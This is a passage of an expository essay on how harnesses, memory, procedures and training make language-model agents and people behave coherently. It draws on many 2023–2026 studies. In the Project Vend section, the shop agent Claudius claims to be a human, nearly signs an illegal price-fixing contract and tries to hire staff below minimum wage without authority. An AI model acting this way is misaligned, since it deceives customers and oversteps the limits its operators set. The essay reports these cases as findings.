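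*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks, such as two questions to answer or two pieces of office work, and required them to start the one they chose. More capable models made fewer circular choices, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. This doesn't strictly contradict the ladder results, since a model can avoid circular choices in one set of options and still reverse itself when someone slightly improves an option. The evidence that more capable models are more coherent is therefore strong for circular choices but doubtful for choices in general.

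Even coherent choices may not reflect goals that guide a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the choices of seven models to rank outcomes for each one, and these rankings predicted about 94% of the model's further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

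When AI judges compared two entries without knowing the promised outcomes, they favored the one written for the model's preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When only one of the two prompts urged the model to try hard, the judges favored the entry from that prompt 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't lead them to. Training may have taught them to work equally well for most prizes, and preferences might still affect which tasks they choose. Even so, the result weakens any inference from a model's orderly choices to the conclusion that a single goal directs everything it does.

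### Easy questions, many times over

A model with no conflicting preferences could still fail to do the same simple thing twice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a family four times.

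The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they would get all 16 attempts right only 85.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. More capable models were generally more reliable.

The leading models got all 16 attempts right much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. With an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Both consistent and inconsistent errors therefore remained common in November 2026.

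Giving models more room to reason usually made them more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 attempts rose from 63.1% at low reasoning effort to 80.5% at high effort. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger reasoning allowances slightly reduced error incoherence in most models. These results are compatible with the link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors, because errors were more inconsistent in attempts that ran unusually long for a given question.

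The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Each person tried a question only once, so the study can't show whether people would have been more consistent than the models.

### Coherent processes without coherent minds

People in an online debate about AI risk raised the possibility that a capable system could behave coherently even if no mind inside it were coherent. The debate began with doubts about whether capability and coherence go together. People who want to achieve more earn money, take courses or befriend powerful people, while those who want to become more coherent might go on a long walk and think about what they really want. These activities compete for time, and some people spend years examining themselves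 without achieving much else. A mind that learned from a huge range of examples might likewise become very capable and still have inconsistent habits.

One reply was that tasks, rather than minds, require coherence. A firm that spends five years building a bridge can't finish if the design changes every week, so it has to keep thousands of actions directed toward the same bridge. But its engineers can come and go, disagree and want different things from life.

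For an AI agent, the process includes its instructions, notes and checks as well as the model's weights. A model with no stable goal of its own might still pursue one steadily inside a good harness. Experiments that add or remove parts of the harness can test this claim. If the claim is true, developers who search only the weights for a dangerous goal could miss one that exists only in the running system.

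Others in the debate doubted that models would stay unchanged inside coherent processes. Companies want agents that can work for weeks, and training models on such long tasks may give them lasting aims. Critics of this view replied that models mostly try to follow each instruction and don't seek out more tasks. Those who held it cited tests in which following instructions didn't fully explain what models did. Part of the disagreement is factual, and evidence from longer-running agents should help settle that part.

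An essay on AI risk argues that people learn many separate planning behaviors from one another, rather than developing a general ability to plan from simple reflexes. For example, someone who orders a cake a week before a party probably learned to do so from other people. The cake arrives too long after the order for them to have learned this by trial and error. Similarly, a student may start looking at colleges because everyone at school is doing it, without working out how college would serve some lifelong goal.

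On this account, people copied those who succeeded, so over thousands of years the habits that spread were often ones that served a goal. Some roles explicitly require a goal. A company founder, for example, is supposed to have an ambition and explain how each decision serves it. If the account is right, culture supplies much of the coherence over time that people credit to their own foresight. There would also be less reason to expect a hidden general planner to emerge inside an AI, because the AI might have to learn particular planning behaviors that developers could observe.

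The evidence for this account is mostly introspection, which can't easily distinguish a copied habit from a plan. A student might start looking at colleges because their friends are and still compare the costs carefully. Even if people learn to plan from one another, AI need not learn the same way. Language models can pick up planning habits from human writing, and developers can then reward them directly for finishing long tasks.

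## Memory, task lists and planners in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its context window can hold. An early instruction or decision that drops out of the window can't affect what the agent does next unless the harness saved it and brings it back. To keep agents coherent over time, developers have tried solutions familiar from office work, including notes, task lists, required checks and managers.

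### From a task queue to a relay of sessions

In 2023, the projects Auto-GPT and BabyAGI ran a language model in a loop with a task queue, lasting memory and web access. Zhou, Chai and colleagues argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) that even these basic harnesses could sustain behavior that no single prompt could. Other early systems gave agents roles and explicit procedures, or saved an agent's comments on its failed attempts for it to read before trying again.

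Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, a November 2025 post by the developer of the Claude models, describes a more orderly harness for writing software. Suppose a user asks for an office chat program. The work goes roughly like this:

1. An initializer agent turns the request into a list of features, such as "a user can delete a message", and gives each one a flag that records whether it passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a setup script and a version history, which stores every saved change to the code.
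2. A new session starts with an empty context window. The agent reads the progress file and the version history to find out where the work stands, then picks a feature that doesn't pass yet.
3. The agent builds and tests that one feature, updates its flag, saves the change and writes in the progress file what it has done.
4. Another session starts with an empty window and repeats steps 2 and 3, until every feature passes.

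AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a conference talk on this method, reports that the team kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that format.

Each new session is much like Ben, who took over Anna's job of issuing permits for market stalls. It has a defined task and written files, so it doesn't need to have been there from the start. Successive sessions also run the same model, so some of their agreement may come from its weights, just as Ben may act like Anna because they went to the same college.

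By March 2026, Anthropic had divided the work among three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which built complete applications over several hours. The company wrote that harness design had a substantial effect on long coding runs. Only a test without the feature list could show how much of that effect came from the list. The result might change with the next model, since Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the assumptions behind a harness can become outdated as models improve.

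### Recall and recognition

Zhou and colleagues use an idea from Donald Norman, who studied how tools affect thinking, to explain why a list could help a model that can already write good code. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling everything the household needs with the easier one of recognizing each item on the page, but it doesn't enlarge the shopper's memory. A map similarly shows distances and directions that a traveler would otherwise have to work out.

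The feature list does the same for an agent. An agent starting a new session with only the code would have to think of every feature the user might have wanted before it could tell whether the chat program was finished. With the list, it only has to look for features that haven't passed.

Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to procedures and communication. An agent with a written procedure can combine steps that someone has already tested instead of improvising them. Fixed message formats mean it doesn't have to guess how to address a tool or another agent. The researchers connect written procedures with consistency because a model that works out a long procedure afresh each time may do it differently each time. They interpret how engineers build agents but don't test whether the agents become more consistent.

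Norman's account also suggests that a list will fail when an item isn't in view at the moment it's needed, because people can't recognize what they can't see. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes the related point that an agent may answer correctly when asked separately about its name, role and rules, yet never have all of them in its context when it chooses an action. For example, a travel agent program might look up a client's budget at one step and the client's dates at another, then pay for a hotel with only the dates in its context. It would then overspend, even though it could state the budget correctly if asked.

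### A shop with procedures and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested office methods in a small shop that a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius better tools. It could now track customers and orders, compare suppliers with a web browser, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. If it had bought a cube for $60 in March, it would still see that price when an employee haggled over the cube in April.

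Claudius also had to follow procedures. In the first phase, it tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date as soon as someone asked for a new product. Its new instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counted this among the most effective changes and concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures give an organization a kind of memory that helps workers avoid common mistakes.

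Giving Claudius a manager worked less well. A second agent, the CEO Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it.

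Cash, the shop's CEO agent, told Claudius to "execute with discipline", yet the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash. One likely reason Cash didn't help more is that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Similarly, if a merchant writes 45 instead of 54 on both sides of a ledger, the mistake goes unnoticed because the two entries agree. The price check was more useful because it used information from outside the model.

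A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other company merchandise, much of it at a profit. Anthropic attributes part of this success to a clear division of labor, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. So adding an agent with a different job seems to have helped more than adding a supervisor.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. This is weak evidence for any one part of the harness, because the model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains. The effect of the required checks on prices and delivery dates is easier to trace, but nobody compared otherwise identical shops with and without those checks.

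The procedures, such as the one for pricing snacks, didn't cover everything. Claudius and Cash were ready to make a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After hearing of thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ people.

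### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Profits and completed tasks measure success, but an agent might succeed more often and still be inconsistent. Researchers can distinguish success from consistency by measuring how often the agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task, as Kelly and colleagues did with easy questions. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

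Here are three imaginary agents, each with three attempts at every task:

| Agent | Success on one attempt | Success on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 6 tasks in 10 every time | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 22% |
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 70% | 34% |

A harness that raised an agent's chance of success on every task from 60% to 70% would raise the last figure by 12 points because the agent succeeded more often. The figure would rise by 38 points if a harness made the agent solve the same six tasks every time, even though the average number of successes stayed the same. Researchers need both columns to distinguish the two effects.

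Real agents fall in between. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o, now long out of date, completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, all eight would have succeeded only about 2% of the time, so again much of the failure must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

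Khanal and colleagues built a larger test of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from less than 5 minutes to more than 2 hours each. Ten models with publicly available weights tried every task three times in each of two harnesses. In the plainer harness, average success on one attempt fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The decline was steep for software but slight for document processing, perhaps because some document tasks that take a person an hour need only a few actions from an agent.

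As one remedy, they recommend splitting a long task into short ones and restarting the agent for each, much as Anthropic's harness does. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from about 80% to 93%, its rate on the shortest. That estimate looks too high, because every part has to succeed. If a long task consists of four short ones, each with an independent 93% chance of success, the agent will complete all four only about 75% of the time.

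Splitting a task helps much more if a test catches each failure and the agent tries again. With one retry for each part, and the same 93% chance of success on the retry, the figure rises to about 98%. If this is right, the tests used to set the flags in the feature list may matter as much as the list itself.

### A scratchpad that didn't help

The other harness that Khanal and colleagues used had a scratchpad. The agent could write notes whenever it liked, and the harness showed the model all of them at every step. On tasks that would take a person half an hour or more, Khanal and colleagues counted six of the ten models as worse off with the scratchpad and the other four as unaffected.

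Three models each lost about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet two of them count as worse off and the third as unaffected. Four other models had clearer losses, from 0.06 for Mistral Nemo to 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, which fell from 0.85 to 0.71. An earlier trial of the scratchpad, with only 19 tasks, had mixed results.

These scores give partial credit for each completed part of a task, so they show that the scratchpad lowered success for some models. The comparison doesn't measure the scratchpad's effect on consistency, because it isn't based on success in all three attempts. All ten models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better at deciding what to write down.

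Still, the result counts against the view that more notes make a more coherent agent. Khanal and colleagues blame the note-taking itself, because writing each note used up one of the agent's limited number of steps and the growing pile of notes took up space at every later step. Anthropic gives developers a related reason for keeping notes short, saying that models have a limited "attention budget" and work best with the smallest set of text that is really useful.

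The notes may also have been largely redundant, because the plain harness already gave the agent the history of its own work at each step. A progress file is different, since an agent that reads it in a later session has no other memory of the work.

### What happens when the facts have left the window

If redundancy is the explanation, notes should help much more once the original information is no longer in the context window. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) created this situation in *Memory in the Loop* with four GPT-5-class models. The agents had a six-turn conversation about a trip and then had to recall five facts, but the harness kept only a limited amount of the conversation in context.

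Without a memory store, the agents recalled none of the five facts in any run. With one, the models' averages ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 facts. The facts they missed were in the store, but the agents looked there only once per run and saw only eight notes. They had saved up to 17, many of them duplicates. When Khan and Lipizzi added a filter that blocked duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, and the agents recalled all five facts in 18 of the 20 runs.

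This is a clear removal test and one of the few that give evidence about repeated success. Without memory, the agents failed completely every time. With filtered memory, they got the answer right almost as consistently. Memory therefore produced a huge gain in success, while consistency was high either way. The size of the gain is not surprising, because the facts were no longer available anywhere else. Much the same was true of the students whose reminders displayed the word they had to type.

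Agents can also keep facts available without a store. When Khan and Lipizzi told them to restate the facts in every reply, the agents also recalled all five. This works for a short list but gets more expensive as the conversation continues, and by the 25th turn the filtered store was cheaper for every model.

In another experiment, Khan and Lipizzi measured one kind of incoherence directly by counting how often an agent repeated an action. Before each action, the harness searched the store for an equivalent earlier one. They fixed the time allowed for these lookups each turn and varied the store's speed. With a nearly instant store, the agents took none of 12 possible redundant actions. With a delay of 15 milliseconds, they took about 1.5 on average, and with a delay of 110 milliseconds, which left no time for any lookup, they took 7.2.

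The store's contents and the models were the same across these conditions, so this is strong evidence that the lookups prevented the repetition. It also shows that having a record isn't enough, because the agents at the slowest setting still had a complete list of what they had done, but it was of no use to them.

### Reminders at the right moment

In longer tasks, an agent can lose track of information that is still in its context window. It may note a requirement early and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that has already failed. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a second agent that only kept notes and gave reminders.

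At every step, this memory agent read the last eight messages and updated a bank of notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. It then sent the working agent either a short reminder or nothing. In one customer-service task, a passenger claimed to have Gold status, though the airline's records listed the passenger as an ordinary member. The working agent paid compensation on the passenger's word when it had no reminder, but relied on the records when it had one.

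Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 32 of 85 command-line tasks without reminders and 39 with them. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37 without reminders and 39 with them. Each agent tried each task only once in each condition, so a difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and the experiment can't show whether reminders made either agent more consistent.

Wu and colleagues also took their system apart to see which pieces mattered. They gave Sonnet 4.5 several kinds of help on 278 customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company:

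| Help for the working agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| All the notes, at every step | 58.6% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| A reminder only when it seems useful | 61.2% |
| Advice from a second agent that keeps no notes | 60.8% |

Showing the agent all the notes helped least, which fits the idea that too much text hinders it. But choosing when to stay silent made no real difference to the overall average, though it did slightly better than constant reminders when the three companies were weighted equally.

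The last row makes it hardest to credit memory with the improvement. An adviser without notes did almost as well overall, although it did worse than no help on the airline tasks. The adviser was Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the one it was helping, so some of the gain probably came from the stronger model's advice. Gains were smaller when Opus 4.6 helped another copy of itself, which fits this explanation, though a stronger model also has less room to improve.

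Bad reminders can make an agent perform worse. When Wu and colleagues had a much smaller model with no special training give the reminders, the working agent's average score on another set of tasks fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.693. After they trained the same small model on when to give reminders, the agent's average rose to 0.734.

In a typical harness, the agent has to realize that it needs a note and then search for it, much as someone must remember to check a diary. Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, instead attached each note to a condition that triggers its delivery. For example, the harness delivers a note to run the tests when the agent is about to release a program.

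This closely resembles Gollwitzer's if-then plans, except that the software detects the "if", which a person has to notice unaided. The harness therefore does more of the work that memory would otherwise do.

The test had 173 tasks in simulated email, messaging and other personal apps, with 724 checkpoints in total. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. It passed 29.5% of the checkpoints with an ordinary memory store called Mem0, and 41.2% when it received each note as the note's condition was met. Another version, which predicted what the agent would need and looked it up in advance, passed 44.3%.

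The share of checkpoints passed fell from 35.8% early in a task to 23.6% late in it with Mem0, but by only 0.7 points with notes attached to conditions. Late checkpoints often depend on earlier decisions and preferences, so this is some evidence of greater coherence over time as well as greater overall success. However, Zhuang and colleagues compared kinds of memory and had no group of agents without it, so the results don't measure how much memory itself adds.

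To check how much timing contributed, they made Mem0 search for notes whenever an action called for personal information. Its score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, about halfway to the 41.2% achieved with conditional notes. The extra searches nearly doubled both the time each task took and the amount of text the agent had to read. So an agent may have the right note in storage and still need something outside it to trigger the search.

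## How outside supports become inner abilities, in children and in models

Young children, like many AI agents, often need something outside them to prompt the next step. A father watching his daughter do a jigsaw might say, "Find the corners first." The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that children gradually learn to guide themselves with such remarks. At first the girl acts on her father's words. Later she says "corners first" aloud when she is alone with a puzzle, and eventually she only thinks it. Psychologists call talking aloud to oneself private speech and the silent version inner speech.

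A theory of internalization explains how outside supports become a child's inner abilities. Engineers now try to produce the same change in language models by training them until they no longer need their notes or procedures. In both cases it is hard to show that the support produced the ability, because children also mature and models also improve for other reasons.

### Talking to oneself

The evidence broadly supports the sequence Vygotsky described. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) reports that private speech usually appears at age 2 or 3, peaks at about 5, and then gives way to whispering and muttering as inner speech increases. Some studies also find more private speech during harder tasks. *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) describes a similar pattern over shorter periods, in which people of any age talk to themselves while they struggle with a demanding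 task and do so less as they get better at it.

Researchers can test whether inner speech helps with a task by having people repeat words aloud, which interferes with inner speech. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, children moved rings between poles to match a pattern, a common test of planning. They did worse while repeating words aloud than while tapping a foot. The children who normally talked to themselves most were the most affected, though only when the experimenters had told them to plan ahead. These results suggest that children use inner speech to plan. Similar experiments with adults have had conflicting results, perhaps because adults can solve such puzzles by picturing the moves.

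These experiments don't show that the words originally came from adults. A 1976 study of tutoring by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross comes closer to addressing that question, and it gave psychology the term "scaffolding". It described how a tutor helped 30 children, aged 3 to 5, build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, and stepped in to simplify the task, point out a mismatch or show how two blocks fitted together. The youngest children mostly needed demonstrations, while the oldest needed little more than confirmation.

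Unlike a ledger, this kind of scaffolding is meant to be temporary. But Wood and colleagues had no comparison group without a tutor, and the 5-year-olds may have needed less help simply because they were older.

### An imagined abacus and a year of school support

The mental abacus is a clearer case of a tool becoming an inner ability. Children learn to add by sliding beads on a real abacus, then practice until they can do it by imagining the beads. In a study published in 2012, Michael Frank and David Barner found that children in India who had learned the method seemed to store the picture column by column, within the usual limits of visual memory. Doing a verbal task at the same time disrupted their calculations relatively little, unlike those of people without the training. The children had therefore internalized mainly a picture, so internalization doesn't always work through speech.

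Barner, Frank and colleagues later ran a randomized trial with 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged 5 to 7 at the start. For three years, some learned the mental abacus while the others spent the time on ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic mental abilities didn't improve. Children who started with better spatial memory learned the method better. The benefit was narrow, like the advantages the Vai gained from their script, and the trial didn't measure how coherently the children behaved.

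A trial in Malawi did measure coherence. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues (2018) studied a program that gave randomly chosen girls in secondary school a year of financial support for their education. These girls missed less school, dropped out less often and did better in a qualifying exam than those who weren't chosen. Four years later, the researchers had both groups make choices under different budgets and scored the choices on the consistency index. Those who had received the support were more consistent, even after the researchers allowed for changes in other cognitive and personality measures.

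This is some of the best evidence that an institution can leave people more coherent after its support ends. Random assignment rules out selection, and nobody was helping the girls when they made their choices. The improvement also carried over to a task the program had not taught. But the program gave them money as well as schooling, and the money may have changed their lives in other ways.

In England, by contrast, a reform that kept people in school longer had no detectable effect on the quality of their choices. The government raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and James Banks, Leandro Carvalho and Francisco Perez-Arce later tested about 2,700 people born shortly before or after the cutoff. Their results, published in 2019, showed that the reform had increased people's education and income. Perhaps a year of schooling matters more to a girl in Malawi who might otherwise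 drop out, or perhaps the effect fades by late middle age. Neither study tested whether schooling makes people keep their plans or behave the same way at home and at work.

### Training a model to do without its notes

Suppose a language model plays a game in which it must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. It plays better with notes from earlier games, but the notes take up part of its context window in every game. Context distillation trains the model to play without the notes as it would with them.

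Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, do this with a teacher model that has the notes and a student model that doesn't. The two can start as identical copies. The student writes an answer. At each point in that answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to choose each possible next word. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity smaller:

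*L* = average of (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *D*(*S*(*x*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>) ‖ *T*(*c*, *x*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>))

Here *x* is the question, *c* is the notes, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the student has written before word *t*, and *n* is the number of words in the answer. *S* and *T* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next word, and the average covers many questions and answers. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is:

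*D*(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *S*(*w*) × ln(*S*(*w*) / *T*(*w*))

where *w* runs over the possible next words. Suppose the next word must be "left" or "right", and the notes lead the teacher to give "left" a probability of 90%. If the student gives each word 50%, *D* is about 0.51. If the student moves to 80% for "left", *D* falls to 0.04, and at 90% it is zero. Only the teacher's side of the formula contains *c*, so the student has to learn to behave as if the notes were there.

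Ye and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems and two games, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. They used a different small model for each task.

| Task | Before training, no notes | Before training, with notes | After training, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |

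The models kept the benefit after the notes were removed, but each model's score on a separate test of following instructions fell by about half a point.

It is less clear that the models had absorbed the content of the notes. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that distilling simple, generic instructions that contain no knowledge about the task can also improve performance substantially. Part of the gain may come from making the model less uncertain about what to write. A good experiment would therefore include a comparison model trained with generic advice instead of the notes.

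Another useful test is to give a model back the prompt it has internalized. A cook who knows a recipe by heart can still read it without spoiling the dish, but in *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that returning the prompt lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. This could happen because the training objective controls only how the model answers without the prompt. When they also penalized the model for answering differently with the prompt than without it, the prompt overturned correct answers less often in 12 of the 14 combinations.

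### Internalizing a procedure

Notes are a fixed text, but a harness can also take a model through a slower procedure. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) used one to help a model predict the criminal charge in a legal case. The harness looked up similar cases, had the model draft an answer, and then looked up cases that supported or challenged the draft before the model gave its final answer. They also used this approach to classify chemical reactions. They trained the model to give directly the kind of answer it would have given after the whole procedure.

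| Model | Charges (score out of 100) | Reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no harness | 55.3 | 30.1% |
| Untrained, with harness | 60.2 | 79.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no harness | 62.4 | 90.0% |
| Trained on the procedure, no harness | 69.5 | 90.8% |
| Trained on the procedure, with harness | 68.4 | 83.6% |

The third row is a better baseline for the fourth than the first row is, because any training on these tasks helps, and a comparison with the first row would exaggerate what the procedure taught. Compared with the third row, the procedure added seven points for legal charges but less than one for chemical reactions. Putting the harness back made the trained model slightly worse on legal charges and much worse on chemical reactions.

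Zhao and colleagues also point out that training can't replace live access to outside information. A model can learn to compare a case with its precedents, but it can't learn in advance what a client will write tomorrow. Similarly, an agent could learn to keep a progress file but would still have to read it to find out what was done in an earlier session.

How trainers withdraw a support also seems to matter. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on household tasks in a text game, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. They gave the model files of written guidance, called skills. They kept only the files that still helped, and lowered the limit from six to three and then to none. This is close to what the tutor did with the wooden blocks.

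After this training, the model completed 87.9% of tasks without the files and 86.3% with them. When Lu and colleagues instead allowed all six files throughout training, the model's completion rate fell 13.3 points once the files were removed. Having the files throughout training had evidently caused some of that dependence, as the promise of reminders seems to have done with Dupre and Ball's students.

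### What carries over and what gets lost

A model that had only memorized its guidance would do badly on tasks that needed different guidance. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillCore*. They took recordings of agents that had used skills for jobs such as finding bugs, deleted the skill text, kept the actions that followed it, and trained models on the result. An AI judge then compared the smaller model's work before and after training, without the skill text in either case. The judge preferred the trained version 82.8% of the time, and 82.2% of the time for skills that never appeared in the training data.

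A comparison model trained on the same recordings, but with the skill text left in, won only 58.9% of the time, so removing the text made a difference. However, the judge saw only short continuations of tasks, not finished work, and the improvement on new skills could partly reflect better general working habits.

The training also made the models much less likely to open skills they still needed. Some skills contain information that a model can't work out, such as how to use a company's private software. The smaller model opened such skills in 50.0% of the cases that called for them before training and in 13.2% afterward. The larger model dropped from 65.4% to 7.0%. Mixing in some unedited recordings fixed this, but the models then gained less on tasks where they had no skill text.

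Deleting a scaffold from the recordings can also leave references to it behind. Suppose an agent wrote "according to the task guidance" while it had a skill in its context. If the trainers delete the skill but keep that remark, they reward the model for citing guidance it can't see. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that such references are common in successful recordings and can carry over into the trained models.

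### Long tasks and unfamiliar harnesses

Developers also train models inside a harness on tasks that take hours. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) taught a model to reproduce the results of research papers. They began with recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing such work. The recordings were too long for the model's context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each one. After this training, the model's average number of turns per task rose from 115 to 733, and its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100.

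The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the patterns of action that earn a reward. They lengthened the time limit in stages, and the score rose to 62.6. The model had learned to keep working productively for much longer. But every piece of the recordings had the task at the top, so the model did not practice keeping to a goal that had left the context window.

A model may also learn to rely on the harness it trains in. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) warns that some models come to depend on the harness for cues about when to reflect and when to stop, and then fail to plan for themselves in a harness without those cues.

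Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well training carries over to unfamiliar harnesses. They made 243 harnesses by combining three versions of each of five parts, including the instructions, the tools and the way the harness manages context. They then tested a small model on one set of office-style tasks in 18 harnesses that were kept out of its training. On average, it completed 18% of the tasks before training, 37% after reinforcement learning in a single harness, and 53% after reinforcement learning in a separate set of 18.

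On harder professional tasks in Claude Code, a commercial harness also new to the model, its success rate was 6.8% before training, 5.8% after training in one harness and 14.8% after training in 18. A larger model did benefit from single-harness training on these tasks. Even so, much of what a model learns in one harness can be specific to that harness, and varying the harness seems to help it learn the task itself.

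### Removing parts of a harness as models improve

Anthropic's harness for building software provides a removal test across several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it seemed to be running out of context, which Anthropic called "context anxiety". Summarizing the earlier conversation didn't solve the problem, so the harness restarted the model with an empty context window. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, so Anthropic dropped these resets, which it said had become "dead weight".

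Opus 4.5 still worked in sprints, building one feature at a time and submitting each to an evaluator. When Opus 4.6 came out, the developers were already trying to simplify the harness. They had first cut it back drastically, but the results got worse and they couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so they then removed one part at a time.

Opus 4.6 didn't need the sprints, and in one run it worked coherently for over two hours without them to build a music program. The planner was still useful, because without it the model began building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator, which now checked the work only at the end, also found faults, including a recording button that didn't record anything. But the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could already do reliably.

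This is informative as a case study, but the developers relied largely on their own judgment of a few applications. They also changed the model along with the harness. A full test would run the older and newer models several times with and without each part of the harness, and count how often the work succeeded.

Even a full test wouldn't show why a newer model needs less help. It may have internalized a procedure from recordings of earlier models working in a harness. Or it may have become more capable in general, as an older child might manage the blocks without ever having had a tutor. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 plans more carefully, sustains work for longer and retrieves information better from long contexts, and either explanation could account for these improvements.

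The resets are the least convincing example of internalization. They worked around a bad habit in one model, and a model without the habit didn't need to learn anything from them. The harness also still summarized old text for Opus 4.5, so another support was managing its context. Working in sprints is a better candidate, because dividing a job into parts is a procedure a model can learn. The planner's benefit is ambiguous because its instructions told it to be ambitious, and a line in the builder's own prompt might have had some of the same effect.

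Testing models in unfamiliar harnesses could help distinguish the explanations. If a model has learned to divide up its work only in the style of one harness, it should do worse when the tools and instructions change, as Bai and colleagues' models did. If it has become better at planning in general, its performance should decline less. But a model trained in many harnesses might also decline little, so this test alone can't settle the matter.

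Developers could get a clearer answer by copying the design of the Malawi trial. They would train two identical models on the same tasks for the same amount of time, one with recordings of work done in sprints and the other with recordings of work done without them. They would then test both without sprints. If only the first model's work stayed coherent, it would have learned something from the sprints that general practice had not taught.

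## Whether scaffolds can create goals or only serve existing ones

A model that learns to work in sprints gains a new way of working but not necessarily a new aim. The same may be true of people who keep ledgers, since the parent who saved for a boiler wanted a warm house before opening a ledger.

On one view, scaffolds only direct drives that people already have. The philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act; it only shows people how to get what their passions make them want. The same could be true of ledgers, offices and markets. On the opposite view, scaffolds can create goals. Someone who joins a bank or puts on a step counter may come to want something new. Scaffolds would then give people some of their goals, as well as helping them pursue their goals consistently.

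### Means that become ends

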